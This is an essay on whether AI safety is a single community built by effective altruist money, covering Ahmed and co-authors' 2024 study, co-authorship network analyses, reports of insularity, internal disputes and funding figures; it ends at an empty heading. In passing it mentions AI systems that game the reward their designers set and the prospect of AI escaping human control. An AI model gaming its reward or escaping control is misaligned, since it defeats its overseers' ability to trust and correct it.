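# The critique of AI safety as a community built by effective altruist funding

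## The study by Ahmed and her co-authors

AI safety, as most people in the field use the term, is research and advocacy that aims to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2022, some social scientists and other critics have argued that the people who do this work form one community, that effective altruist money helped to build it, and that its fears reached governments and newspapers through good organisation as well as argument. Much of the debate goes back to one study, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. Other critics make much stronger claims than the study does, and readers often confuse their claims with the study's.

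Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Oxford philosophers founded it around 2010, influenced by Peter Singer's utilitarian case for helping the distant poor, and its early recommendations included deworming pills and malaria nets. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, grew out of the same circle. Part of the argument for it is that the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, so even a small cut in the chance of losing that future may do more good than a large benefit to people today. This reasoning led to an interest in existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the concept to that institute, an Oxford centre that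 announced its closure on 16 April 2024, two days after First Monday published the study.

Nick Bostrom, who ran that institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, were early in treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most tasks) as an existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from them to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that recast the worry as five engineering problems, including systems that game the reward their designers set. Some writers use the term "AI safety" far more broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine an account on which any project that tries to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and they find that it fits badly with how people in the field think and talk. Ahmed and her co-authors use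 the term for the field concerned with catastrophe. They distinguish it from AI ethics, which is research and advocacy centred on documented, present harms of AI, such as a hiring program that favours men from a few universities or a face-recognition error that leads police to arrest the wrong person.

### A community and its culture

Ahmed and her co-authors mainly argue that the people drawn together by these ideas now form a single "epistemic community", a term from political science. Peter Haas, writing in 1992 about how experts influence international agreements, used it to mean a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field who share four characteristics. They hold common values that give them a reason to act, agree on what causes the problem and what would fix it, use the same criteria to judge whether a claim is valid, and work for common policies.

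Ahmed and her co-authors use a shorter definition from Schopmans (2022): a community with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. This definition is easier to satisfy, because people can share values and methods and still disagree about what governments should do. Ahmed said on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink* in 2024 that the AI safety community is very divided over regulation, so the case that it meets Haas's fourth mark is weaker than the label suggests.

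The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina coined the term "epistemic culture" for the practices by which a group makes and certifies what it counts as knowledge. Her 1999 book compared particle physicists with molecular biologists, who establish facts in quite different ways. The term "epistemic community" instead concerns who belongs to a group and what they want from governments. Haas applied it to the atmospheric scientists and officials who pressed for a treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1980s. Their epistemic culture was how they had satisfied themselves that the ozone layer was thinning. They took readings from the ground in Antarctica year after year, checked them against satellite data, and distrusted a number until they had confirmed it with a second instrument.

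Ahmed and her co-authors study how moral convictions and claims to knowledge become fused, so that someone who adopts one tends to adopt the other. They circulated the paper in 2023 as "Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety", and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) lists it under that title. The published title replaces "community" with "culture".

### How the study came about

The study was prompted by the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up in 2022 to make grants to longtermist causes. Ahmed had known people from this world as a graduate student at Berkeley, where they struck her as a close-knit group on the edge of the mainstream. She told the journalist Justin Hendrix on his podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she expected the new money to strengthen a group that already had members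 in influential places. She also noticed that some of the Future Fund's money went to computer science professors who wanted a semester free of teaching and thought of it as just another grant, without looking into the philosophy behind it.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved. The community went on to grow, but Ahmed recalls asking her colleagues at the time what the point of the research would be if the whole community were gone in a year. They answered that they would at least understand how an AI hype cycle works and what beliefs it can lead people to build a career on.

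Ahmed and her co-authors ask how the community develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices. They describe their work as an analysis of the community's "landscape", and Ahmed told Overthink that they began with the Future Fund and looked early on at the careers site 80,000 Hours. She also mentioned interviews, in which most people came across as very earnest. Alongside the study, she and the same colleagues ran a companion project on the everyday work of people who do alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans want). Princeton CITP, the university centre where the group worked, announced a seminar on both projects.

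The authors chose to describe this one community closely and said they would not explore parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in depth. That is a reasonable choice for a first study, but it leaves open whether AI safety differs in kind or only in degree from the many academic fields that also have a canon, a careers network, a few rich patrons and a sense of mission.

The paper came out in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. In their introduction to its seven contributions, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Burrell told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power that had trouble getting published, and that the contributors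 reviewed one another's work, a slightly awkward arrangement for a study of how a like-minded group certifies its own knowledge. Metcalf added that the editors wanted supportive peer review because earlier referees had found several of the papers too negative or too sweeping about the people they described.

### The four sites

Ahmed and her co-authors locate the community's culture in four "sites": web forums and career advising, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed presented each of them at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, some months before the study was published, and Valenzuela and Harding (2024) wrote up her talk in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. All four operate in the open. "Field-building", the word in the study's title, is the movement's own term, and EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as growing, shaping or otherwise improving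 AI safety as an intellectual community.

The forums are LessWrong, where people interested in sharpening their reasoning have long discussed AI, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Members write up ideas there quickly, so the archive serves as the community's collective memory. Only people whom the moderators judge to be experts may contribute to the Alignment Forum, which Ahmed compared to a substitute for a journal. A post can therefore gain standing, and other researchers can build on it, before any outside referee has seen it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk, in creating their own channels, got rid of academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

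Career advising brings people into AI safety. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and ends up building language models at a tech company. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation named for the length of a working life, offers a real version of that path, from long reading material to a job board. When it released its main profile on AI catastrophe, Hilton explained in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that the text was for readers who had spent some time on the site but did not otherwise know EA. The organisation ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and AI safety scored well on neglectedness because so few people worked on it. Ahmed told Overthink that the field is no longer neglected. By 80,000 Hours' own test, that should lower its score, though by how much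 depends on how large one thinks the danger is.

She also listed the backgrounds of the people who tend to join. Most have degrees in computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some come from physics and philosophy. They do not have to be effective altruists to join. Ahmed has repeatedly met people in EA-branded clothing who told her they did not really identify with the movement and simply liked the people in it.

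Forecasting puts dates on concerns about the far future. On platforms such as Metaculus, users assign probabilities to future events, including the arrival of much more capable AI. According to Valenzuela and Harding, Ahmed argued that the field rests on the premise that such systems are possible and increasingly likely within decades. In her view, as they report it, forecasts therefore give people a reason to do safety research and to join in, especially when AI progresses faster than forecasters expected. On this account, a forecast that turns out too slow attracts people at least as well as an accurate one. This is a fair observation about psychology, but it omits that dated predictions about what AI will be able to do come true or fail in public, which sets forecasting apart from most ways of making knowledge. Predictions of extinction can't be tested in the same way, because nobody would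 be around to check one that came true.

Ahmed called research papers the most important of the four. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, or at EA-funded non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, produce much of the work, increasingly in partnership with universities. Alignment is the clearest example of a moral conviction becoming a technical subject. The conviction is that AGI could lead to utopia or to the end of humanity, depending on whether it shares human values. Ahmed told Overthink that the research programme is then to find out what those values are, encode them in AI systems, and test whether the systems stay aligned under various conditions. Described this way, the programme is ordinary computer science, and a newcomer can work on it for years without settling whether the original conviction was right.

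The quality of the resulting knowledge varies by type of work. Researchers submit much of the technical work to computer science conferences, where outsiders referee it and the wider AI field debates it, so the comparison with a closed in-house journal applies mainly to the conceptual writing on the forums. Ahmed's work with alignment researchers found a different weakness, a lack of agreement on how to measure progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides a little independent evidence on how the research is checked. Of the ten alignment papers Navaie coded, none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their limitations. With only ten papers and one coder, these results are at most suggestive, and Navaie gives no comparable count for ordinary machine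 learning papers.

Prize competitions offer large sums for work on the community's questions, and they reach AI researchers who would never read LessWrong. The funder sets the question and picks the judges, so an entrant must take the problem as given, at least while writing the entry. The Future Fund ran one such contest. Ahmed thought prizes arguably did less than the other three sites to keep the community going, but included them because they are so characteristic of it.

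This account does not depend on anyone having acted in bad faith. Ahmed meant it partly as a warning, but in the discussion after the Stanford talk she also suggested that researchers on fairness and accountability might learn from how well AI safety builds its community.

### What Ahmed has said since

Ahmed goes further in interviews than in the paper she co-wrote. When she first presented the work at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure, given the disclosures that accompany tobacco-funded research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found the reverse, and that she and her colleagues had come across forum posts in which people advised each other to omit or play down a project's connection with EA. She did not say how many posts they had found. Playing down a label is different from concealing a donor, though the distinction may matter little to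 a reader who wants to know whose ideas they are dealing with.

In the same conversation she warned policymakers against giving in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety, using biological weapons as her example. She argued that instructions for making them have been on the internet since its beginning and that the hard part is physical, so a rule against AI-made weapons might take years of effort and prevent nothing, while problems with solutions ready for testing were neglected. The notes to a later, undated podcast, Computer Says Maybe, describe her view of AI safety as a community sustained by its own "reproduced urgency" and by American fear of China. Her argument about weapons is about priorities, and it depends on a premise she did not defend at any length, that AI adds little to what a would-be attacker can already do. If AI can also guide someone through the laboratory work, it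 could increase the danger even though the instructions are already online.

She was more generous on Overthink, where she agreed with a friend who thought things could "get really weird really soon" and did not want to discard everything the community was working on. She praised narrow technical fixes, such as watermarks that show when a machine wrote a text, but doubted that such work needed a story about saving humanity. She also wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when that time was up, which is between 2027 and 2029 counting from 2024.

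By 2026 Ahmed had turned her attention to the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* she said that philanthropic money places journalism fellows in major newsrooms, that some of them arrive already holding AI safety's assumptions, and that this raises the question of whether they are laundering an ideology through the news. She added that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field. Non-experts may take their views for the consensus, which Jaźwińska increasingly regards as a distortion, based on her recent research with Ahmed. A fifth is a large share if the lists are meant to represent AI research as a whole, but it is less surprising if they are meant to record influence, as their title indicates.

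### Four claims that get run together

People who cite the study, for or against, tend to have one or more of these in mind:

1. AI safety is one community.
2. EA money built it.
3. It has shaped how the public and governments see AI risk, at the expense of other concerns.
4. Its conclusions therefore deserve less trust.

That AI safety is one community is the paper's own thesis, and the four sites are the evidence for it.

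Ahmed and her co-authors are more careful about the role of money than many of their readers. They date the community to the early 2000s, before effective altruism had a name, and write that the Future Fund's grants strengthened and expanded it. They call EA's ideas, rather than its grants, foundational to the field. Ahmed came closer to saying that funding built the community when she told Overthink that the mix of EA and AI safety would not have gained public attention so quickly without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. Even so, her claim was about prominence, and the community could have existed in obscurity without the money. Metcalf described to Hendrix a deliberate effort to change the course of science, with money drawing researchers and policy people into a particular ideology. Émile Torres, a philosopher who worked on AI safety for part of a decade inside the movement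 and then became one of its fiercest critics, emphasizes belief and places the ideology before most of the investors' billions. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres groups EA and longtermism with transhumanism and several older techno-utopian creeds under the acronym TESCREAL, and holds that without them hardly anyone would be talking about AGI.

Ahmed and her co-authors write in their abstract and introduction that the AI safety community increasingly shapes how industry, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI. This is open to dispute. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis that also treats AI safety as an epistemic community, Kalish asks why the community has failed to win lasting influence over policy in the United States and China, and blames the rivalry between the two countries. The abstract and introduction of Ahmed's paper do not support the further claim that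 other concerns lost out because of the community's influence. Ahmed makes this claim in interviews, and Metcalf implies it when he asks how much oxygen EA-funded congressional fellowships use up. Establishing it would require measuring attention to other harms of AI with and without the community's efforts, but Ahmed and her co-authors had set the neighbouring communities aside.

Ahmed and her co-authors write that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims. That is a reason to examine the claims more closely, though some of them may still be true. Harsher critics have already judged the ideology. Metcalf calls it anti-human and ungrounded in science. Torres argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe, as longtermists define it, would itself be a disaster for most of humanity, because their definition includes the loss of a post-human utopia. These objections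 are to what the community believes and wants, so they would be just as strong if it had never been funded.

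## Whether AI safety is one community

Critics of AI safety's funding or ideology assume that the field is one community. If it is, its researchers should hold much the same values, accept the same kinds of evidence and work mostly with one another. The assumption would be weaker if they collaborated freely with outsiders or disagreed about what the danger is and how to study it.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas that brought "multiple communities under the umbrella" of a single epistemic community. Because Ahmed and her co-authors already allow for different origins, the existence of several groups counts against their account only if the groups differ in their values or in how they establish what they know.

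### Who works with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the ties between researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers as pure safety if they matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if they matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if they matched both. They classified authors in the same way, based on their papers.

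Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same camp, either safety or ethics. If two camps of similar size mixed at random, about half would. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. Both are lower than the overall figure because each link between the camps is counted in both camps' totals.

The measure inflates these figures because a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who signed it, so co-authors tend to end up in the same camp however open the field is. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but that does not remove the problem, because the shuffled labels no longer come from the papers. Mixed authors, who use the vocabulary of both sides, make up 51.0% of authors with two or more papers, so the field is less divided than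 the 83.1% figure implies. The three percentages fit together exactly if the count has only two camps, which suggests that it either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to the nearer side.

The finding about bridges is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a handful of people. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the ordinary shape of co-authorship networks, where a few prolific people connect almost everybody. (The abstract attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.)

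Their count of pairs of researchers connected through co-authors is more informative. Within five co-author steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. The figure for pairs with one researcher from each camp is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% if the camp labels were assigned at random. So safety researchers are more tightly knit than ethics researchers, as Ahmed's account would predict, and there is some distance between the camps. But two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, and at seven steps the shortfall in cross-camp connections relative to random labels is not statistically significant.

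### Which work counts as AI safety

The safety keywords include "interpretability", "jailbreaking", "out-of-distribution" and "validation". Someone who makes language models harder to trick can therefore count as a safety researcher without having read Bostrom or visited LessWrong, so the network includes many people Ahmed and her co-authors were not describing.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, covers a wider range of research. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for work on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", followed up the citations of eleven influential papers, and narrowed the results to 383 papers by reading them. They sorted these into eight groups. The largest deals with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its data contain errors. The few papers directly about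 existential risk are in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering long practised in fields like aviation, and that it is a mistake to identify it with existential risk.

A search for "robust" will find a lot of work on robustness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and their search stopped in November 2023. Ahmed and her co-authors could accept every number in the review and reply that it covers different people from the ones they studied. But the review does show that "AI safety researchers" is a poor name for the group they studied, since many people who do AI safety research may not share that group's beliefs.

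Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three accounts of AI safety. The broadest, the Safety Conception, includes any work to reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that applies the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude Bostrom's theoretical arguments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers who would accept the Safety Conception if asked often follow the Catastrophic Conception in their work. One of their examples of the Catastrophic Conception is the definition that Ahmed and her co-authors use.

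The answer depends largely on which conception one chooses. On the Safety Conception, AI safety isn't one community, because it includes AI ethics researchers who are among the sharpest critics of the community funded by effective altruists. On the Catastrophic Conception, its members share a central concern by definition, but how much else they share and how closed the group is remain open questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception because the boundaries of a field affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. Their argument is about how people should use the term, so one can accept it and still agree with Ahmed that a narrower community exists.

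Some of the blurring was deliberate. *Alignment and safety part one*, a short history by a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and describes it as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by adding problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly succeeded. The institute's other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher, a label that people had popularised to reverse the broadening. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli object to the broadening for a different reason, arguing that "safety" has stretched beyond its meaning in safety science to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm.

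### What the two fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a sample closer to the community. They added papers and preprints from 35 prominent safety labs and individual researchers to their earlier collection, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. They compared these with all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, using a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the concerns of both.

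By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 combined them in depth and 32 attacked the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but any paper that scores low on both scales counts as disengaged. A paper on the circuits inside a language model has no obvious reason to discuss hiring bias, and most specialised papers in any science ignore neighbouring fields. A more informative finding is that 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to the other field. Ethics papers were also over four times as likely to reject the other side's framing outright, though this was rare in both fields (1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers). On this evidence, the safety literature is no more closed to ethics than the ethics literature is to safety.

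The finer categories are less reliable than the headline figure. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only fair to moderate (0.38 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.62 and 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, but this is a weaker check because the revised scores were not independent of the model.

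The two fields share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but their researchers often want different things from the solutions. Ethics researchers study explanations that people can use to challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers look inside models to monitor and control them. The fields overlap most directly on values. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 deals with robustness to attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. Some approaches are mostly confined to one field. Methods that involve the people affected are almost absent from the safety papers, and attempts to imagine the world after AGI appear only in safety papers.

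Standards of evidence divide the two fields less than one might expect. In each field, about three quarters of the papers that engage with the other discuss what a safety test can establish.

### The charge of insularity

The case that AI safety is a closed social world rests mainly on reporting, since published papers are poor evidence of social ties. In late 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is also a large funder of AI safety, described a field where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving it. Many live in Berkeley, San Francisco or London, and their colleagues are often also their friends, housemates or partners. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

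The arrangement has drawbacks for the research. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, ignore the usual venues and so reinvent existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in those venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. All of these answers suggest a group that does not expect to learn much from outsiders, which is close to what Ahmed means by a separate epistemic culture.

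Some of the habits are common to machine learning as a whole, however. Researchers across the field now post work online before peer review because, as one safety researcher complained, even the fastest conferences take about three months. Academics in other fields also marry one another. AI safety is also becoming less insular. Transformer reports that it has become a very popular subject in computer science departments, and that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Many of these people still enter through the field's own programmes, but their numbers will make it harder to hold them to one outlook.

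Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, rejects the charge altogether. He points to members in many countries and professions, including people who build AI and stand to lose from regulation. But he includes people who have only raised similar doubts and never called themselves members, and he concedes that nobody can define the community precisely. It is hard to call a group defined this loosely either insular or an epistemic community.

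### Disagreement inside the field

People in AI safety disagree about whether they are one community. Richard Ngo (2024), then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community tends to act in ways that increase its own power, whatever its members intend. One reason he gave was that it is more focused on "elites with homogeneous motivations" than most other communities.

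Readers objected to the word "community". One said that the people interested in AI safety were too varied to form one, since they included established academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that Ngo should have blamed the Bay Area alignment community. Another thought even that was too broad, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, did not belong with the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Ngo answered that this was like a Protestant insisting that Episcopalians and Baptists have nothing to do with each other, because the differences seem much larger to insiders than to outsiders.

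Ngo proposed two tests of whether AI safety is one community, how fiercely its factions fight and how many policies they share. He had a good case on policy, because most of the factions support interpretability research, AI legislation and efforts to alert politicians to the danger. The fighting was worse than he had allowed for. A defender of Lightcone said that Open Philanthropy could not fund it, and that they had themselves tried, within what seemed reasonable bounds, to get the EA community to shut down. At least one participant became less willing to group Lightcone with the rest. Both tests are for a political alliance, though, and allies can back the same bill while distrusting each other's reasoning.

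*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts published by the research organisation FAR AI, shows disagreement about the reasoning itself. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of the 17 experts accepted to some degree the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments like Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Eight called the field too insular. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern for safety had played a part in the founding of all three.

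The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the disagreement in these numbers. Each count is also a minimum, because the interviewer did not ask everyone about every topic. Many participants criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which is why they were on the list.

That last point is close to what unites the field. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) identifies the likelihood of AI escaping human control as the main disagreement between the alignment and ethics camps, and lists many other questions on which people's views don't divide by camp, such as whether recent progress is a real step change. The evidence supports calling AI safety a community in a limited sense. It has a fairly small, sociable core whose members think AI could bring catastrophe, learn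 the subject in the same places and often want similar laws. Around that core is a much larger body of technical researchers who work on many of the same problems for their own reasons.

The definition that Ahmed and her co-authors adopted requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and the core meets the first requirement better than the second. Complaints about abstract argument in FAR AI's interviews suggest that its methods are less widely shared. Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work, saying there had been no capable models to experiment on, but he thought that by the time of his interview the best work was all empirical. The more safety researchers turn to empirical work, the more their methods become those of machine learning in general, which people with no fear of catastrophe also use.

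## What effective altruist money paid for and what it influenced

Most organisations at the core of AI safety have depended on a handful of donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Funders' records are good evidence of what the money bought but much poorer evidence of what it changed, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

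### How much money there was

Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in AI grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026, including $352 million in August. If these figures cover roughly the same kind of work, Coefficient will commit more in 2026 than in all previous years together. Its published running totals are lower than these figures imply. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed over $450 million in spring 2025, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy later reported more than $580 million. The counts probably differ in what they include and in how quickly staff add new grants.

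The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares the main funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and it counts some money twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
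| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

With the smaller funds included, Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the total in 2025 and will probably supply a little over half in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the oldest small funds, is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds.

The FTX Future Fund gave less to AI safety than one might expect from its fame. The Future Fund (2022) reported that by June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI and $34 million for effective altruism itself. Its staff had hoped an open call would attract founders from outside the movement, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's topics. This fits the view of Ahmed and her co-authors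 that the fund strengthened an existing community.

The fund also offered to pay for criticism of its own beliefs. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who led it, announced the AI Worldview Prize, with awards from $15,000 to $1.5 million. He estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it with catastrophic results. Anyone whose published analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. Readers commenting on the announcement pointed out that entrants couldn't win by arguing that the fund was worried about the wrong aspect of AI, or that another cause mattered more. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline. Beckstead, who had left the fund by then, wrote that it was very unlikely to pay any prizes and referred entrants to a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

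### Checking the half-billion figure

The best-known total comes from a critic, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote in Techdirt's *2023* that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into "AI existential risk". The four funders she named had given about $425 million up to 2023: Open Philanthropy about $330 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $53 million, the Future Fund $32 million (some of which it may never have paid) and the Long-Term Future Fund $10 million. Three large cryptocurrency gifts from individuals bring the total to about $470 million, so her figure was rounded up but fair.

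Weiss-Blatt's later figure of more than $1 billion, which Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, is less sound. In a post on X, kept on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that her earlier totals had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which received the sum as a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Adding it to other funders' grants mixes money received with money spent. The donation is also hard to reconcile with her 2023 statement that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds. Coefficient's grants alone have since passed $1 billion, so her figure is now about right, though for a different reason.

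These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, while Microsoft agreed to invest over two hundred times as much in OpenAI. But by a rough estimate, donors were paying for at least as much safety research as the companies were, since the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together cost $32 million a year at the time.

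AI safety was also a minor part of effective altruist giving for a long time. By 2023 it had received about 12% of the money given by Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and global health had received far more. Whatever the movement's leaders privately thought, this spending counts against Weiss-Blatt's argument in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* that help for the poor was only ever the movement's public face. She quotes some awkward forum posts, including one from 2015 in which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

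AI safety received about a third of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 (total from Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). It should receive about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient is on track to give in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2023 that the half-billion dollars spent on AI safety could have saved 100,000 lives if spent on malaria. His objection is stronger now that the sums are larger, at least for anyone who thinks the AI work achieves little.

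### What the grants built

The evidence that this money built organisations is strong. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was small, and concentrated on building institutions and increasing the supply of trained people, as Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* explains. Besides choosing among applications, its staff identify gaps in the field, recruit founders to fill them and help the new groups get started, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an insider's description of the work. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

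The ideas behind AI safety are older than Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had existed for more than a decade by 2015, and Campos and Schiff credit them with most of the early influential articles. Open Philanthropy's money turned a small intellectual circle into a profession. It also helped the industry the circle worried about, through a $30 million grant in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit. Some people in AI safety think the grant sped up the technology they fear, while others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and there is no way to find out who is right.

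A funder this large can also shift a field's output by choosing whom to support, without changing anyone's mind. This is funding selection. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, answered complaints about it from other effective altruists around the end of 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Muehlhauser agreed that it did not think itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, and that it was short of promising proposals and had millions of dollars available for them. He also shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised the leading AI companies, to show that Open Philanthropy did not require its grantees to be polite about them. (The list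 wrongly included two journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded.)

One critic answered that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its tastes determined what people bothered to start. Muehlhauser disputed the number, and by Berger's figures other donors supplied about a fifth in 2025. Coefficient Giving tells prospective donors that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas, so some selection certainly happens. That exchange was about political leanings, however, while the critics of AI safety are concerned about selection in favour of people who expect catastrophe. This is harder to document, but the programme's purpose makes it likely. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the "vast majority" of the work it funded was still aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

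### Fellows in Washington

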